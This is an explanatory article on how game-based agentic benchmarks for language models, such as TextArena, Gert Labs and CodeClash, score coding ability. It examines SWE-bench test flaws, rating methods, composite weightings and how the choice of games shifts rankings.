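# Game-based agentic benchmarks for language models: what their coding scores measure

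## How a game becomes a test of a language model

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In a game-based benchmark, the tasks are games, and the model either chooses the moves itself or writes a program that plays in its place. Software runs many games, combines the results and ranks the models. Readers often take the score as a measure of coding ability, since much of it can come from programs the models wrote.

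An *environment* is a single game or simulation with its own rules, actions and scoring. A benchmark's *environment pool* is the set of environments that count towards its overall score.

### Tic-tac-toe in three modes

*TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open collection of text-based games that includes tic-tac-toe. The model plays it by *direct play*, meaning it chooses each move itself while the game runs. The software sends the model the rules and the current board as text, with a number in brackets for each free square. The model replies in text, and the software finds the move in the reply, updates the board and sends it to the other player. This repeats until one player has three in a row or the board is full. The score depends on who won.

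Small procedural rules matter in these tests. In *Skill Issue*, Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026) told models to put their final move inside a marked box so that the software could find it. A model that submitted an illegal move got a chance to correct it and immediately lost the game if it didn't. Because the first player has an advantage in tic-tac-toe, each pairing played 400 games with one model going first and 400 with the other going first. The score was wins minus losses, divided by the number of games, so it could range from −1 to 1.

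Such a margin reflects more than knowledge of tic-tac-toe. Cheng and colleagues had copies of one small model, Gemma-4-E4B, play each other with the game text in different languages. The copy that read and reasoned in German had an average margin of −0.22, and the copy that did both in English had +0.25. When the German copy kept its German game text but reasoned in English, its margin rose to +0.20, although the rules and the board were the same. Guertler and colleagues similarly warn that their own rankings depend partly on whether a model understands the rules and the format. Some models reveal their cards or their secret role mid-game. The same caution applies to other direct-play benchmarks, including *BALROG* (2024), a suite of six environments whose hardest is the dungeon game NetHack, and Orak, which uses well-known video games.

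In *code play*, the model writes a program beforehand, and the program chooses the moves. In the simplest form, *one-shot coding*, the model receives the rules and a description of the form its program must take, for instance a function that takes the nine squares as input and returns the number of a free one. The model submits the program without running it first. The software then plays the program against other programs and scores it on the results.

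A good tic-tac-toe program is short. Fewer than 6,000 positions can arise, so the program can search every continuation and never lose. A model that miscounts a diagonal in direct play may still write this search correctly. It may also introduce a bug that makes the program pick an occupied square in one rare position, and the program will then repeat that error every time the position comes up.

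In *agentic coding*, the model can catch such a mistake before it submits, because it can run its program, try it against a practice opponent, read the error messages and revise the code. The score still comes from the final program's matches, but it also depends on the *harness*, the software around the model that gives it tools, feedback and limits on turns or time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 shows how much such limits can matter on a task outside games, rebuilding a program from its compiled form and its documentation. The model passed 83% of the hidden tests after one working session and 93% after five, with each session continuing from the previous one's code. Two benchmarks could therefore both report "agentic coding" but give the same model different scores because one allows more work. Gert Labs ranks models on direct play, one-shot coding and agentic coding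 together, so its ranking also depends on how the three are combined.

A *sample* is one independent attempt by a model, such as one newly written program or one game the model plays directly. A *match* is one run of a game between fixed players. A thousand matches with the same tic-tac-toe program will show precisely how good that program is, but they give little idea of what the model would write if asked again. DuelLab, another code-play benchmark, studies how many programs and matches a ranking needs.

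### The trouble with fixed tests

Most coding benchmarks grade a program with *unit tests* rather than by playing it against opponents. A unit test is a small check that runs a piece of the code and compares the result with an expected one. A unit test that requires a tic-tac-toe program to open in the centre would be a bad test, because every opening move leads to a draw if both sides then play perfectly, and a faultless program that opens in a corner would fail.

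Flaws of this kind have damaged SWE-bench, the best-known coding benchmark. Released in 2023, it takes its tasks from real bug reports and requests in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report or request and the project's code, and returns a change to the code, called a patch. The patch must pass all of a set of hidden tests. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass on the repaired code, while others check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The score on those 500 became a standard figure in announcements of new models.

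By early 2026 progress had slowed. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it was unclear whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In one task the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a patch that solves the problem but names the function differently fails.

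That percentage covers only tasks on which o3 had trouble, and comes to about 82 of the 500. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) asked two language models, for every task in the set, whether all reasonable correct fixes would pass the tests. For 23% of the tasks, both answered no. In one of these, a date-entry form must be fixed so that it does not crash when someone enters an enormous year. The hidden test requires the repaired form to return exactly the text "0-0-0", which the bug report never mentions. To check the judges, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests on the flagged tasks and regraded 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% now passed. Loosening the tests lets some patches through on any task, but when the model was made to loosen them on tasks that neither judge had flagged, only 29% passed, well below the 61% on flagged tasks.

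Tests can also be too weak. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an adversarial auditor wrote new tests for patches that had already passed their SWE-bench Verified tests, and 26.8% of the patches failed. The audit judged patches against the original human fix, so a few of the failing patches may be acceptable repairs that behave differently in some corner case.

A model can also pass a SWE-bench task by remembering the solution, because the tasks and their solutions are public and companies train models on public code. OpenAI tested its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and found that all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. It stopped reporting SWE-bench scores in February 2026. Scores kept climbing, and in July Anthropic reported 96.0% for Claude Opus 5. That leaves about 20 failures among 500 tasks, so the model must have passed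 at least 60 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered flawed. It may have guessed the unstated details from each project's conventions, or its training data may have contained the answers, and we can't tell which from the score.

OpenAI had recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement. The pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes this as part of a general pattern in which the field adopts a fixed benchmark, scores approach the ceiling (called *saturation*), and a newer benchmark replaces it.

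Games avoid part of this problem. The software that runs a match checks that the moves are legal and determines who won, so nobody has to write down the correct answer in advance. Any program that wins by legal moves gets credit, whatever approach its author took. Guertler and colleagues also argue that having models play each other helps avoid saturation, because there is no clear upper limit and the benchmark can still rank models as long as they differ in ability.

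The argument holds only for games that are hard enough. Two tic-tac-toe programs that search every continuation will always draw, so the game cannot rank one above the other. A model may also have memorized the solution to a famous game, as it may have memorized the fix for a public bug report. Nim, a game of taking objects from piles, has a complete published solution, and Cheng and colleagues found that small models could sometimes recall and apply it.

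### Scores that depend on the other players

A drawback of testing without a fixed answer is that most game results are *relative scores*, which, unlike unit test results, depend on the other players.

The plainest is the *win rate*, the share of its matches that a player wins, often with a draw as half a win. It treats a win over a strong opponent and a win over a hopeless one alike. A *percentile* is the share of the field that a player does better than, and it has the same weakness in a form that is easy to overlook. Suppose that five models, A to E, finish in that order, and that five weaker models then join and take the last five places. With the percentile as the share of other models that a model beats, the figures change like this:

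| Model | Percentile among 5 | Percentile among 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 |
| B | 75 | 89 |
| C | 50 | 78 |
| D | 25 | 67 |
| E | 0 | 56 |

Model C plays exactly as before, but its mid-table result now looks like a good one. The gap between it and A has shrunk from 50 points to 22.

Ratings try to take the strength of the opponents into account. *LLMArena* (2024), an earlier benchmark of models in multi-player games, uses them in place of win rates for this reason. The most familiar is the *Elo rating*, from chess. If player A has the rating R_A and player B the rating R_B, the formula for A's chance of winning is

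P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A is rated 1600 and its opponent 1500, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, so A's chance of winning is 1/1.56, or 64%. With a 400-point lead it would be 91%. After each match, both ratings move in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted chance. If a rating can move by at most 32 points, A gains about 12 points for a win and loses about 20 for a defeat.

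Elo ratings depend on the order of the matches. This makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but not for programs that stay fixed, so many benchmarks fit a *Bradley-Terry model* instead. It uses the same curve as Elo but is fitted to all the results at once, giving the ratings that make those results most likely. TextArena uses another relative of Elo, TrueSkill, which stores an estimate of each player's skill and how uncertain that estimate is. Every new model there starts with a skill estimate of 25 and a standard deviation of 25/3.

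A Bradley-Terry rating is less affected than a percentile by the five weak newcomers. If they lose every match to A and C, their results give no evidence about which of those two is stronger, so the gap between A and C does not change. But only the gaps between ratings have meaning: adding 100 points to every rating changes no prediction, so a rating of 1600 on one leaderboard cannot be compared with 1600 on another. A single number per player also cannot represent a cycle. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, all by the same margin, the fitted ratings are equal and the formula predicts an even match every time. This can happen in games between programs, where one strategy may exploit another.

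### From match results to a claim about coding

A benchmark's ranking of models depends partly on three choices its designers make. They choose the pool of environments, and a pool full of card games may favour different models than a pool full of mazes. They decide how many samples to take from each model. If the overall result is a *composite score*, which is a weighted sum of several results, they also set the weights. *Decision-weighting* is the share of such a score that comes from direct play. Suppose one model scores 80 in code play and 40 in direct play, and another scores 60 and 70. With these same scores, the first model leads by 72 to 62 at a decision-weighting of 20%, and the second leads by 65 to 60 at 50%.

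Whether a game score measures coding ability is a question of *construct validity*, the psychologists' term for how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Coding ability is a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes as a quantity that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists several kinds of evidence relevant to construct validity. The tasks should cover the important parts of the ability. Writing a tic-tac-toe program shows that a model can turn a page of rules into a working function, but it doesn't involve reading a large body of other people's code. The scores should also agree with those of other coding tests, and more closely than with those of tests of something else. This last condition is hard for games to meet because a program can win through sound code or through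 a clever idea about how to play, and the table of results records only that it won.

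## Gert Labs: three ways of playing combined in one score

Gert Labs ranks language models by a single score that combines direct play, one-shot coding and agentic coding. It uses the word "game" loosely and tests the models in hundreds of environments. When a model plays directly, it makes a decision at every tick of the game's clock. Some environments run in real time and let the model either submit decisions itself or write code that reacts to events, so direct play and code play can overlap.

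Gert Labs explained its reasons in May 2026 in the Hacker News thread *DeepSWE* (ammar_x, 2026), about a new coding benchmark of that name. DeepSWE's developers call it free of *contamination*, the leaking of test material into the data that companies train models on. Gert Labs replied that a benchmark can be called that only when it first appears, and that each DeepSWE task still has one correct answer. It argued that a benchmark needs measurable goals with no single correct answer and no ceiling to keep up with better models.

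Gert Labs runs simulations in which players from several models act together and have many possible actions, so the best strategy depends partly on what the others do. It also rotates its pool of environments, so the games behind the ranking change over time.

### From percentiles to a total

Gert Labs describes its combined score as a modified score based on percentiles against the other players. Code play accounts for about 80% of it, which leaves about 20% for direct play. Gert Labs doesn't say in the thread how it modifies the percentiles, how the 80% divides between one-shot and agentic coding, which environments the pool contains or how many samples each model gets.

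How a benchmark combines results and treats failures can change the order of the models. For example, a hypothetical model with percentiles of 95, 95 and 20 in three environments has a higher median than one with 75 in all three (95 against 75), but a lower average (70 against 75). If a program crashes before its first move, a benchmark can leave it out of the average or count it as a last place. It can also report a separate success rate, the share of attempts that produced a working player.

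A *response-time penalty*, which lowers the score of a model that answers slowly, would be another component of the score. It makes sense in a real-time environment, where the game continues while the model thinks. In code play, a program plays equally well whether it took one minute or ten to write, so a penalty there would measure convenience rather than code quality. Gert Labs lists speeds on its site but cautions readers about comparing them, because several companies host the same open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run), some faster than others. With a penalty, an open-weight model could also rank lower because of the host the testers used.

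One user in ammar_x's thread concluded from the high scores in the agentic coding ranking that the benchmark was already saturated. Its makers replied that percentiles can't saturate, because existing models' scores fall when a strong new model arrives, which always leaves room at the top of the scale.

They are right about the numbers, but the games may no longer separate good models. Suppose twenty programs all play a game almost perfectly and differ only by luck. Percentiles would still spread them from 0 to 100, just as they would if the programs differed in skill. With a plain success rate, a reader would see twenty scores near 100% and know that the game had become too easy. Percentiles hide this, and only repeated samples would show that the order changes from one run to the next.

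Rebalancing also means that the scores can't track progress, since a model's score can fall without any change in its programs.

### Where the order flips

On 27 May 2026, a user in the thread complained that GPT-5.5 and Claude had nearly the same score. The user had given both models long tasks in two private code projects, one in C# and one in Go, and found GPT-5.5 much more careful. The makers agreed that GPT-5.5 significantly outperformed Claude Opus 4.7 in the coding parts of the benchmark. But the total score also includes live decisions in social games, where GPT-5.5 did worse than earlier models.

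If the total is a weighted sum, two models can get the same total with different coding scores. With 80% of the weight on code play and 20% on direct play, a model that leads by 5 points in coding gains 4 points in the total, but loses them again if it trails by 20 points in direct play. A reader who looked only at the total would miss the difference in coding, even though the benchmark had measured it.

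An invented example shows how far the order depends on the decision-weighting. Model A scores 80 in coding and 40 in decisions, and model B scores 70 and 65. Let w be the decision-weighting, as a fraction between 0 and 1. The totals are then

A = 80(1 − w) + 40w = 80 − 40w

B = 70(1 − w) + 65w = 70 − 5w

A and B are equal when 80 − 40w = 70 − 5w, which gives w = 2/7, or about 28.6%. A leads at lower values of w, and B leads at higher ones.

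| Decision-weighting | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 70 |
| 20% | 72 | 69 |
| 28.6% | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| 40% | 64 | 68 |

When two models each lead in one part, their order flips when the weight of the non-coding part equals the coding gap divided by the sum of the two gaps. Here the gaps are 10 and 25, so the order flips at 10/35, or about 29%. Gert Labs gives that part a weight of roughly 20%, so A would be safely ahead. With gaps of 5 and 20, the order would flip at 5/25, or exactly 20%, and "about 80%" for code play would be too vague to show which model is ahead. The model that leads in coding would be ahead with code play at 82% but behind at 78%.

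The right weighting depends on what a reader wants to know, so no test result can settle it. Someone choosing a model to write software has little reason to give social games any weight, while someone who wants a negotiating assistant might give them most of the weight. The makers acknowledge the problem and say they are still looking for a "less arbitrary" way to combine "logical" and social intelligence. Until then, they advise readers to consult the ranking for their own use. They publish a separate ranking for agentic coding, which is better evidence for a claim about coding than the total score.

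The division of the 80% raises the same difficulty within coding. In another comment on the forum, the makers, posting as gertlabs, reported that Chinese models are almost all very good at using tools to improve a program, but that their first attempts rank fairly low. They reported the opposite for Google's Gemini models, which make impressive first attempts but use tools poorly. They said the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI do well at both.

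The description "about 80% code play" leaves out the split between agentic and one-shot coding, which can determine which of two models ranks higher. In an invented example, two models are equal in direct play. Model A, which is better at using tools, scores 85 in agentic coding and 60 in one-shot coding, while model B, which is better on the first attempt, scores 65 and 85. If agentic coding has 50% of the total weight and one-shot coding 30%, A gets 60.5 points from code play and B gets 58, so A ranks higher. If each has 40%, A gets 58 and B gets 60, so B ranks higher.

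gertlabs argues that one-shot coding is worth counting, even though programmers mostly let a model run and correct its code, because a first attempt indicates the hardest problems the model can understand. gertlabs also argues that a model with strong first attempts is less likely to make subtle errors that come from poor understanding. This is plausible for some failures. A model that misunderstands how an auction works may write a program that runs without errors but bids badly, and no error message would reveal the mistake. But a first attempt can also fail because of a misspelt variable name, which one test run would expose. A low one-shot score may therefore reflect poor understanding or carelessness, and the comment gives no breakdown of failures to separate the two. CATArena measures the difference between first and later programs directly.

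### Stated and effective weights

The designers multiply each part of the score by a stated weight, but a part's influence on the ranking also depends on how much the models differ in it. If every model scored 75 in coding, coding would not affect the ranking even with 99% of the weight.

The following four models are invented, with 80% of the weight on coding and 20% on decisions.

| Model | Coding | Decisions | Total |
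|---|---|---|---|
| P | 76 | 30 | 66.8 |
| Q | 74 | 45 | 68.2 |
| R | 72 | 65 | 70.6 |
| S | 70 | 80 | 72.0 |

The combined score ranks the best coder last and the worst coder first. The coding scores span only 6 points, or 4.8 after weighting. The decision scores span 50 points, or 10 after weighting, so they determine the order.

A part's *effective weight* is the share of the variance in the total score that it accounts for. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. When two parts are uncorrelated, each contributes (stated weight × standard deviation)² to the total variance. Suppose coding scores have a standard deviation of 5 and decision scores have one of 20. Coding then contributes (0.8 × 5)² = 16, and decisions contribute (0.2 × 20)² = 16. By this measure, a benchmark with a stated coding weight of 80% is half coding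 and half decisions. If the parts are correlated, the calculation must also divide up the variance they share, but spread still matters.

Percentiles run from 0 to 100 in every environment, whatever the raw scores were, but the spread can become unequal again when the benchmark averages many environments. If the models finish in nearly the same order in twenty coding environments, the best model averages close to 100 and the worst close to 0, while nearly every model averages about 50 across twenty social games that each put them in a different order.

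The size of the effect can be calculated. The average of n percentiles has a standard deviation of

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

where σ is the standard deviation in one environment, about 29 for percentiles, and ρ is the typical correlation between two environments. With 20 environments and a correlation of 0.8, the result is about 26. With a correlation of 0.1, it is about 11. If the coding environments have the high correlation and the social games the low one, the weighted figures are 0.8 × 26 = 20.8 and 0.2 × 11 = 2.2. After squaring, direct play accounts for about 1% of the variance in the total, not 20%, provided that the two parts are uncorrelated.

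The effective weight of direct play in the Gert Labs score could be well above or well below 20%. Gert Labs could resolve this by publishing the standard deviation of each part and the correlations between the parts. It could also divide each part by its standard deviation before combining them, which would make the stated weights more meaningful. But if the models are equally good at social games and their scores differ only by luck, rescaling would make those chance differences count as much as real ones.

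The number of matches can also distort a total. A quick board game may yield thousands of results while a long negotiation yields a few dozen, and a rating fitted to all the results will mostly reflect the board game. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) fits a Bradley-Terry model that balances the games so that those with the most matches cannot dominate the ranking. It also describes each of its ten games by the skills the game requires. Readers can then see which abilities the pool covers, and the designers have to choose games on purpose instead of taking what is available.

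Giving each game equal weight doesn't correct for near-duplicates. If a pool contains five slightly different versions of poker and one maze, poker still accounts for five sixths of the total. Gert Labs' pool has hundreds of environments, but we can't tell from that number alone whether they are very diverse or largely variations on a few ideas.

A more radical approach is to calculate the weights. *Reevaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) is one of several works that treat evaluation itself as a game. One player picks a model and gains when it does well, while the other picks a task and gains when the model does badly on it. The weights come from an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Adding a sixth version of poker makes no difference, because it gives the task player no new way to make the models do badly. This removes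 the problem of duplicates, but the task player will still favour tasks on which models do badly, including tasks that few users care about. The method also doesn't show that the resulting score measures coding.

Using percentiles in a composite score also means that adding other models can reverse the order of two models whose own play hasn't changed. In a hypothetical group of eleven models, J beats 8 of the other 10 in coding and 3 in direct play, while K beats 7 in coding and 6 in direct play. With coding weighted at 80% and direct play at 20%, J has 70 points and K has 68.

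Ten more models now join, all worse at coding than J and K. In direct play, they rank above J and below K. In coding, J now beats 18 of 20 and K beats 17. In direct play, J still beats 3, while K beats 16.

| Model | Coding before | Decisions before | Total before | Coding after | Decisions after | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 80 | 30 | 70 | 90 | 15 | 75 |
| K | 70 | 60 | 68 | 85 | 80 | 84 |

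K overtakes J by a wide margin, though neither model's performance has changed. Gert Labs modifies its percentiles, which may soften this effect. Still, its scores rebalance with each new entry, so anyone who sees two models swap ranks should first check whether the field has changed.

### Does a changing pool prevent contamination?

The makers expect rotation and interacting players to protect the benchmark once large AI companies start trying to climb its ranking. The two measures would protect against different things. The makers say Chinese companies have already taken an interest.

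Rotating the games makes memorized answers less useful, because a company that trains a model on last month's games gains little if this month's are different. But the protection lasts only as long as the new games are new to the model. To test a model over the internet, Gert Labs has to send it the rules, which pass through the host's servers. The host could in principle keep them and train on them. Gert Labs' objection to DeepSWE, that its label holds only at the initial release, also applies to each new environment.

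A new game can also resemble an old one. A company could train its models by having them write programs for thousands of invented games, none of them in the pool, and rewarding the programs that win. This would probably raise its score at Gert Labs even if no test material leaked. The higher score would be deserved if the training also made the model better at ordinary software work. But if the model only got better at writing players for small simulations, the benchmark would no longer measure what readers think it measures, and rotating in more small simulations would not reveal this.

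Interaction between players protects against memorization in a different way, because in many simulations no single program is best against every opponent. A trading program that does well among cautious traders may do badly among aggressive ones. But much of a good program doesn't depend on its opponents' strategies, and a perfect tic-tac-toe program doesn't depend on them at all. Programs also have to read the state of the game correctly, avoid illegal moves, find short paths and stay within a time limit, and a model can learn standard code for all of these tasks.

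*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) takes the opposite approach and keeps the opponents fixed. Each model gets one hour to write a C++ program that plays the strategy game StarCraft: Brood War. The score is the average win rate of five such programs against a roster of competitive programs written by people and some demonstration programs. The best predictor of a model's score was the number of practice games it had played against the seven strongest programs on the roster. This suggests that preparing for known opponents helps, but it doesn't prove that practice caused the wins, because better models may choose to practise more. Practice is part of this test, but a company could take it much further by training a model against the same roster for months.

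Unlike Gert Labs, StarSkirmish has the advantage of a fixed roster of opponents. Adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores, and a rise from one version to the next means that the programs win more often against the same opponents. The roster is also not yet too easy. GPT-6 Astra, the top model in October 2026, won only 7% of its games against the three strongest human-written programs.

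Gert Labs' opponents are harder to prepare for than fixed ones because they keep changing, but they aren't secret, since they come from models that anyone can pay to use. A company could have those models write opponents for games it invents, then train its own model against them. This would cost more than training against fixed opponents, and the company's model might learn general strategy in the process.

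Rotation also makes comparisons harder. If one model played the May pool and another played the November pool, the difference between their percentiles reflects the games as well as the models. Retesting every model avoids this but takes many matches. With 30 models, a new two-player game in which every pair meets requires matches for all 435 pairs, whereas a new model adds only 30 pairs. Lanctot schedules more matches for pairs whose order is still uncertain and fewer for the rest, which cut the number of matches by about 62%. Older models can't be retested, however, if their companies have withdrawn them.

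Gert Labs could use data it probably already has to check whether its defences work. For each model, it could compare the model's standing in environments that appeared after the model's release with its standing in older ones. If a model does much worse in the newer environments while its competitors do not, it has probably benefited from earlier exposure to the old ones.

### Objections from users, and the makers' replies

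Some users doubt that the benchmark tests coding. One saw only games on the site and asked where the coding was. The makers answered that they test coding most heavily, since the models write the programs that play most of the games. The game format lets them score code objectively, compare models directly and keep the test going as models improve. Their answer explains where the coding is, but not how much of a win comes from the quality of the code.

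Another user, in ammar_x's thread, said that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) is less useful on games than on coding or office work. The objection is about training, but it also matters for testing. If skill at games carries over poorly to work, a game score predicts little about work.

In their reply, the makers pointed to growing evidence that models trained on different material with different methods develop nearly identical patterns in their weights. They argued that recognizing a pattern is the same process in a three-dimensional game as in the business software Salesforce. But models with similar internal patterns can still differ in what they do well. In the makers' own results, GPT-5.5 was strong at coding but had slipped at social games, and Gemini models were good at first attempts but poor with tools. Such uneven profiles would be rare if ability carried over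 freely between settings. Finding out whether skill in the coding games carries over to software work requires comparing scores on both.

The sharpest objection was that some rankings looked wrong. In May 2026 MiMo V2.5 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Xiaomi had released a month earlier, ranked second for agentic coding, which the user who complained of saturation found absurd. The benchmark's makers replied that the model is much stronger than people realize, but an outside ranking gives them little support. Vals AI's *MiMo V2.5 Pro* places the model 40th of 45 on Vals AI's index, with an accuracy of 33.84%.

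The two results conflict less than they appear to. The Vals index tests more than agentic coding, and newer models may have pushed MiMo down the list since May. A model could also be unusually good at improving a game program through repeated trials but mediocre at professional tasks. If that explains the difference, the Gert Labs ranking measures a narrower skill, and a reader who took second place to mean second-best for software work would be misled.

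This dispute rests on the question of what would count as evidence that the ranking is right. The makers say they were surprised at how well their first version matched people's experience of coding with the models. That match is some evidence, since a ranking that put the weakest models on top would not be credible. But it is weak evidence, partly because almost any demanding test will put new, large models above old, small ones. Agreement on that broad ordering can't distinguish a test of coding from a test of general ability.

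Impressions are also unreliable. People try different tasks in different languages and with different harnesses, and someone who prefers one company's model may really prefer the tools that come with it. Users have often seen rankings and other people's opinions before forming their own. If two careful users disagree about whether GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 is better, ranking either model first will match one user's experience.

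The makers also use the evidence unevenly. When the ranking matches users' impressions, they count this in its favour. When users find MiMo's position implausible, they conclude that users underrate MiMo. They may be right about MiMo, but users' impressions can support the ranking only if they can also count against it. A stricter check would be to settle the ranking first, have programmers use the models on their own work without knowing which is which, and then compare their preferences with the published order.

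## CodeClash: how the choice of six games decides the ranking

Gert Labs builds its score from hundreds of environments. CodeClash, a benchmark that SWE-bench's developers introduced in November 2025, uses only six, called arenas. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) reports every model's rating in each arena as well as its overall rating, so anyone can remove one game and recalculate the ranking.

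CodeClash tests only agentic coding, and the models never play the games directly. All eight models date from 2025, so the results are not a guide to current ones.

### How a tournament works

Two models play a 15-round tournament of one game. Each keeps its own codebase, a folder of code and notes, for the whole tournament. The folder starts with the game's documentation, the software that runs the game and a simple working program.

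A round begins with the edit phase, in which each model has at most 30 turns to improve its program. In each turn, the model writes a short explanation and one command for Bash, a standard command line. The command might read a file, rewrite a function or run a practice game. The model sees the output before its next turn and can stop early.

In the competition phase, the software first checks that both programs are valid, for instance that they compile. An invalid program loses to a valid one, and two invalid programs tie. If both are valid, the software runs many matches between them, usually 1,000, and the program with the better total result wins the round, by any margin.

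The software then copies the results and the match logs into both codebases, and the next edit phase begins. The logs are the only new information. A model has no memory of earlier rounds beyond any notes or scripts it saved in its codebase, and it has no access to its opponent's code.

The harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model Bash but no special editor or search tool. Yang and colleagues kept it minimal because they wanted to compare models rather than tools, and developers often tune richer harnesses to particular models and benchmarks.

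The eight models form 28 pairs, and each pair played 10 tournaments in each of the 6 arenas. That makes 1,680 tournaments of 15 rounds each, or 25,200 rounds in total. The model that wins more rounds wins the tournament, and a tie goes to whichever model won a round most recently.

The ratings count tournaments rather than rounds, which is sensible because each round starts from the previous round's code, and in most arenas one side tends to win nearly all 15 rounds. Each tournament is therefore one sample from each model, and each pair of models has ten samples per arena. Ten is a small number when a model's programs vary. Yang and colleagues measured the similarity of the ten programs a model wrote when facing the same opponent in BattleSnake, on a scale where 1 means identical text. GPT-5's programs had an average similarity of 0.41 after the first round and 0.16 after the last.

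### Three leaders in six games

In BattleSnake, each program steers a snake that must find food and outlive the other snake. In Halite, programs compete for territory on a grid. RoboCode is a tank duel, and RobotRumble is a battle between teams of small robots. The poker arena uses no-limit Texas Hold'em.

Core War, which dates from 1984, is unlike the other five games. Two programs share a simulated computer memory and take turns executing one instruction. A program loses when all of its running processes have hit an invalid instruction, so players write programs that try to place such instructions where the opponent's program will execute them. Dwarf, a classic example, needs only four instructions to write one of these "bombs" into every fourth memory cell. Players write in Redcode, an assembly-like language that exists only for this game.

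Yang and colleagues fit a Bradley-Terry model to the tournament results and present it on the Elo scale:

| Model | Overall | Core War | Poker | Halite | BattleSnake | RoboCode | RobotRumble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 | 1641 | 1248 | 1408 | 1470 | 1361 | 1423 |
| GPT-5 | 1360 | 1199 | 1599 | 1522 | 1339 | 1409 | 1293 |
| o3 | 1343 | 1348 | 1277 | 1576 | 1357 | 1338 | 1309 |
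| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1223 | 1339 | 1233 | 1111 | 1253 | 1033 | 1361 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1200 | 926 | 1429 | 1185 | 1369 | 1217 | 1092 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1125 | 1043 | 978 | 1186 | 1115 | 1315 | 1044 |
| Grok Code Fast | 1004 | 1170 | 886 | 824 | 833 | 1033 | 1016 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 952 | 929 | 945 | 784 | 860 | 890 | 1057 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads in three arenas, GPT-5 in two and o3 in one. The differences between arenas are far larger than those in the overall column. In Core War, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 442 points ahead of GPT-5, so the formula gives it a 93% chance of winning a tournament between them. In poker, GPT-5 is 351 points ahead and has an 88% chance. GPT-5 mini is second in BattleSnake and poker but last in Core War. The arena ratings have uncertainties of roughly 40 to 70 points, too small to explain these swings.

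The number of players seems to affect the ranking less than the choice of game does. When Yang and colleagues had six of the models play Core War together, the models ranked in the same order as in the two-player version, except that GPT-5 and Grok Code Fast, which had similar ratings, swapped places.

### Removing one game

The simplest way to see how much the pool matters is to average each model's six arena ratings and then leave out one arena at a time. Ratings from different leaderboards are usually not comparable, but here the same eight models play in every arena and their average rating in each is 1200. The averages for the top three are as follows:

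| Arena left out | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1425 | 1394 | 1368 |
| BattleSnake | 1416 | 1404 | 1370 |
| Core War | 1382 | 1432 | 1371 |
| Halite | 1429 | 1368 | 1326 |
| Poker | 1461 | 1352 | 1386 |
| RoboCode | 1438 | 1390 | 1373 |
| RobotRumble | 1426 | 1414 | 1379 |

Without Core War, Claude Sonnet 4.5 drops from 31 points ahead of GPT-5 to 50 points behind. No other single removal changes the leader, though removing poker puts o3 ahead of GPT-5. Adding a second card game with the same ratings as poker would also have put GPT-5 ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, with an average of 1423 to 1400.

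These averages are only an illustration, because Yang and colleagues calculate the overall rating by fitting one Bradley-Terry model to the pooled wins from all six arenas. A model can win at most ten tournaments against each opponent in an arena, so a very large lead in Core War counts for less than it does in a simple average.

The published ratings allow a rough check of whether the result holds under that method. When all pairs play equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the models by total wins, and a model's predicted win probabilities, summed over its tournaments, equal its actual number of wins. Calculated from the ratings, GPT-5's win rate in tournaments outside Core War is about 75% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's is about 71%, so GPT-5 would also lead the pooled ranking.

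Neither order is the true one. Core War rewards a few clever lines in a language that almost nobody uses at work, which is a reason to doubt that it should decide which model is the best coder. But much of GPT-5's position comes from poker, where a program can win through better probability estimates and betting rules as well as through better code. A user learns little from either game about which of the two models writes better business software.

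The broader order is much more stable. The same three models stay in the top three whichever arena is left out of the simple averages, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok Code Fast and Qwen3 Coder always finish sixth, seventh and eighth. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 mini swap fourth and fifth place if Core War or RobotRumble is left out. The six arenas are enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to determine which of the strong ones is best.

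### What the 98% agreement covers

Yang and colleagues call their ranking stable because of a *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. They drew tournaments at random from the results, allowing repeats, until they had a new set of the same size, and then refitted the ratings. They did this 1,000 times, and on average 98% of model pairs kept their published order. A second bootstrap, which simulated new results from the fitted ratings, gave nearly the same figure.

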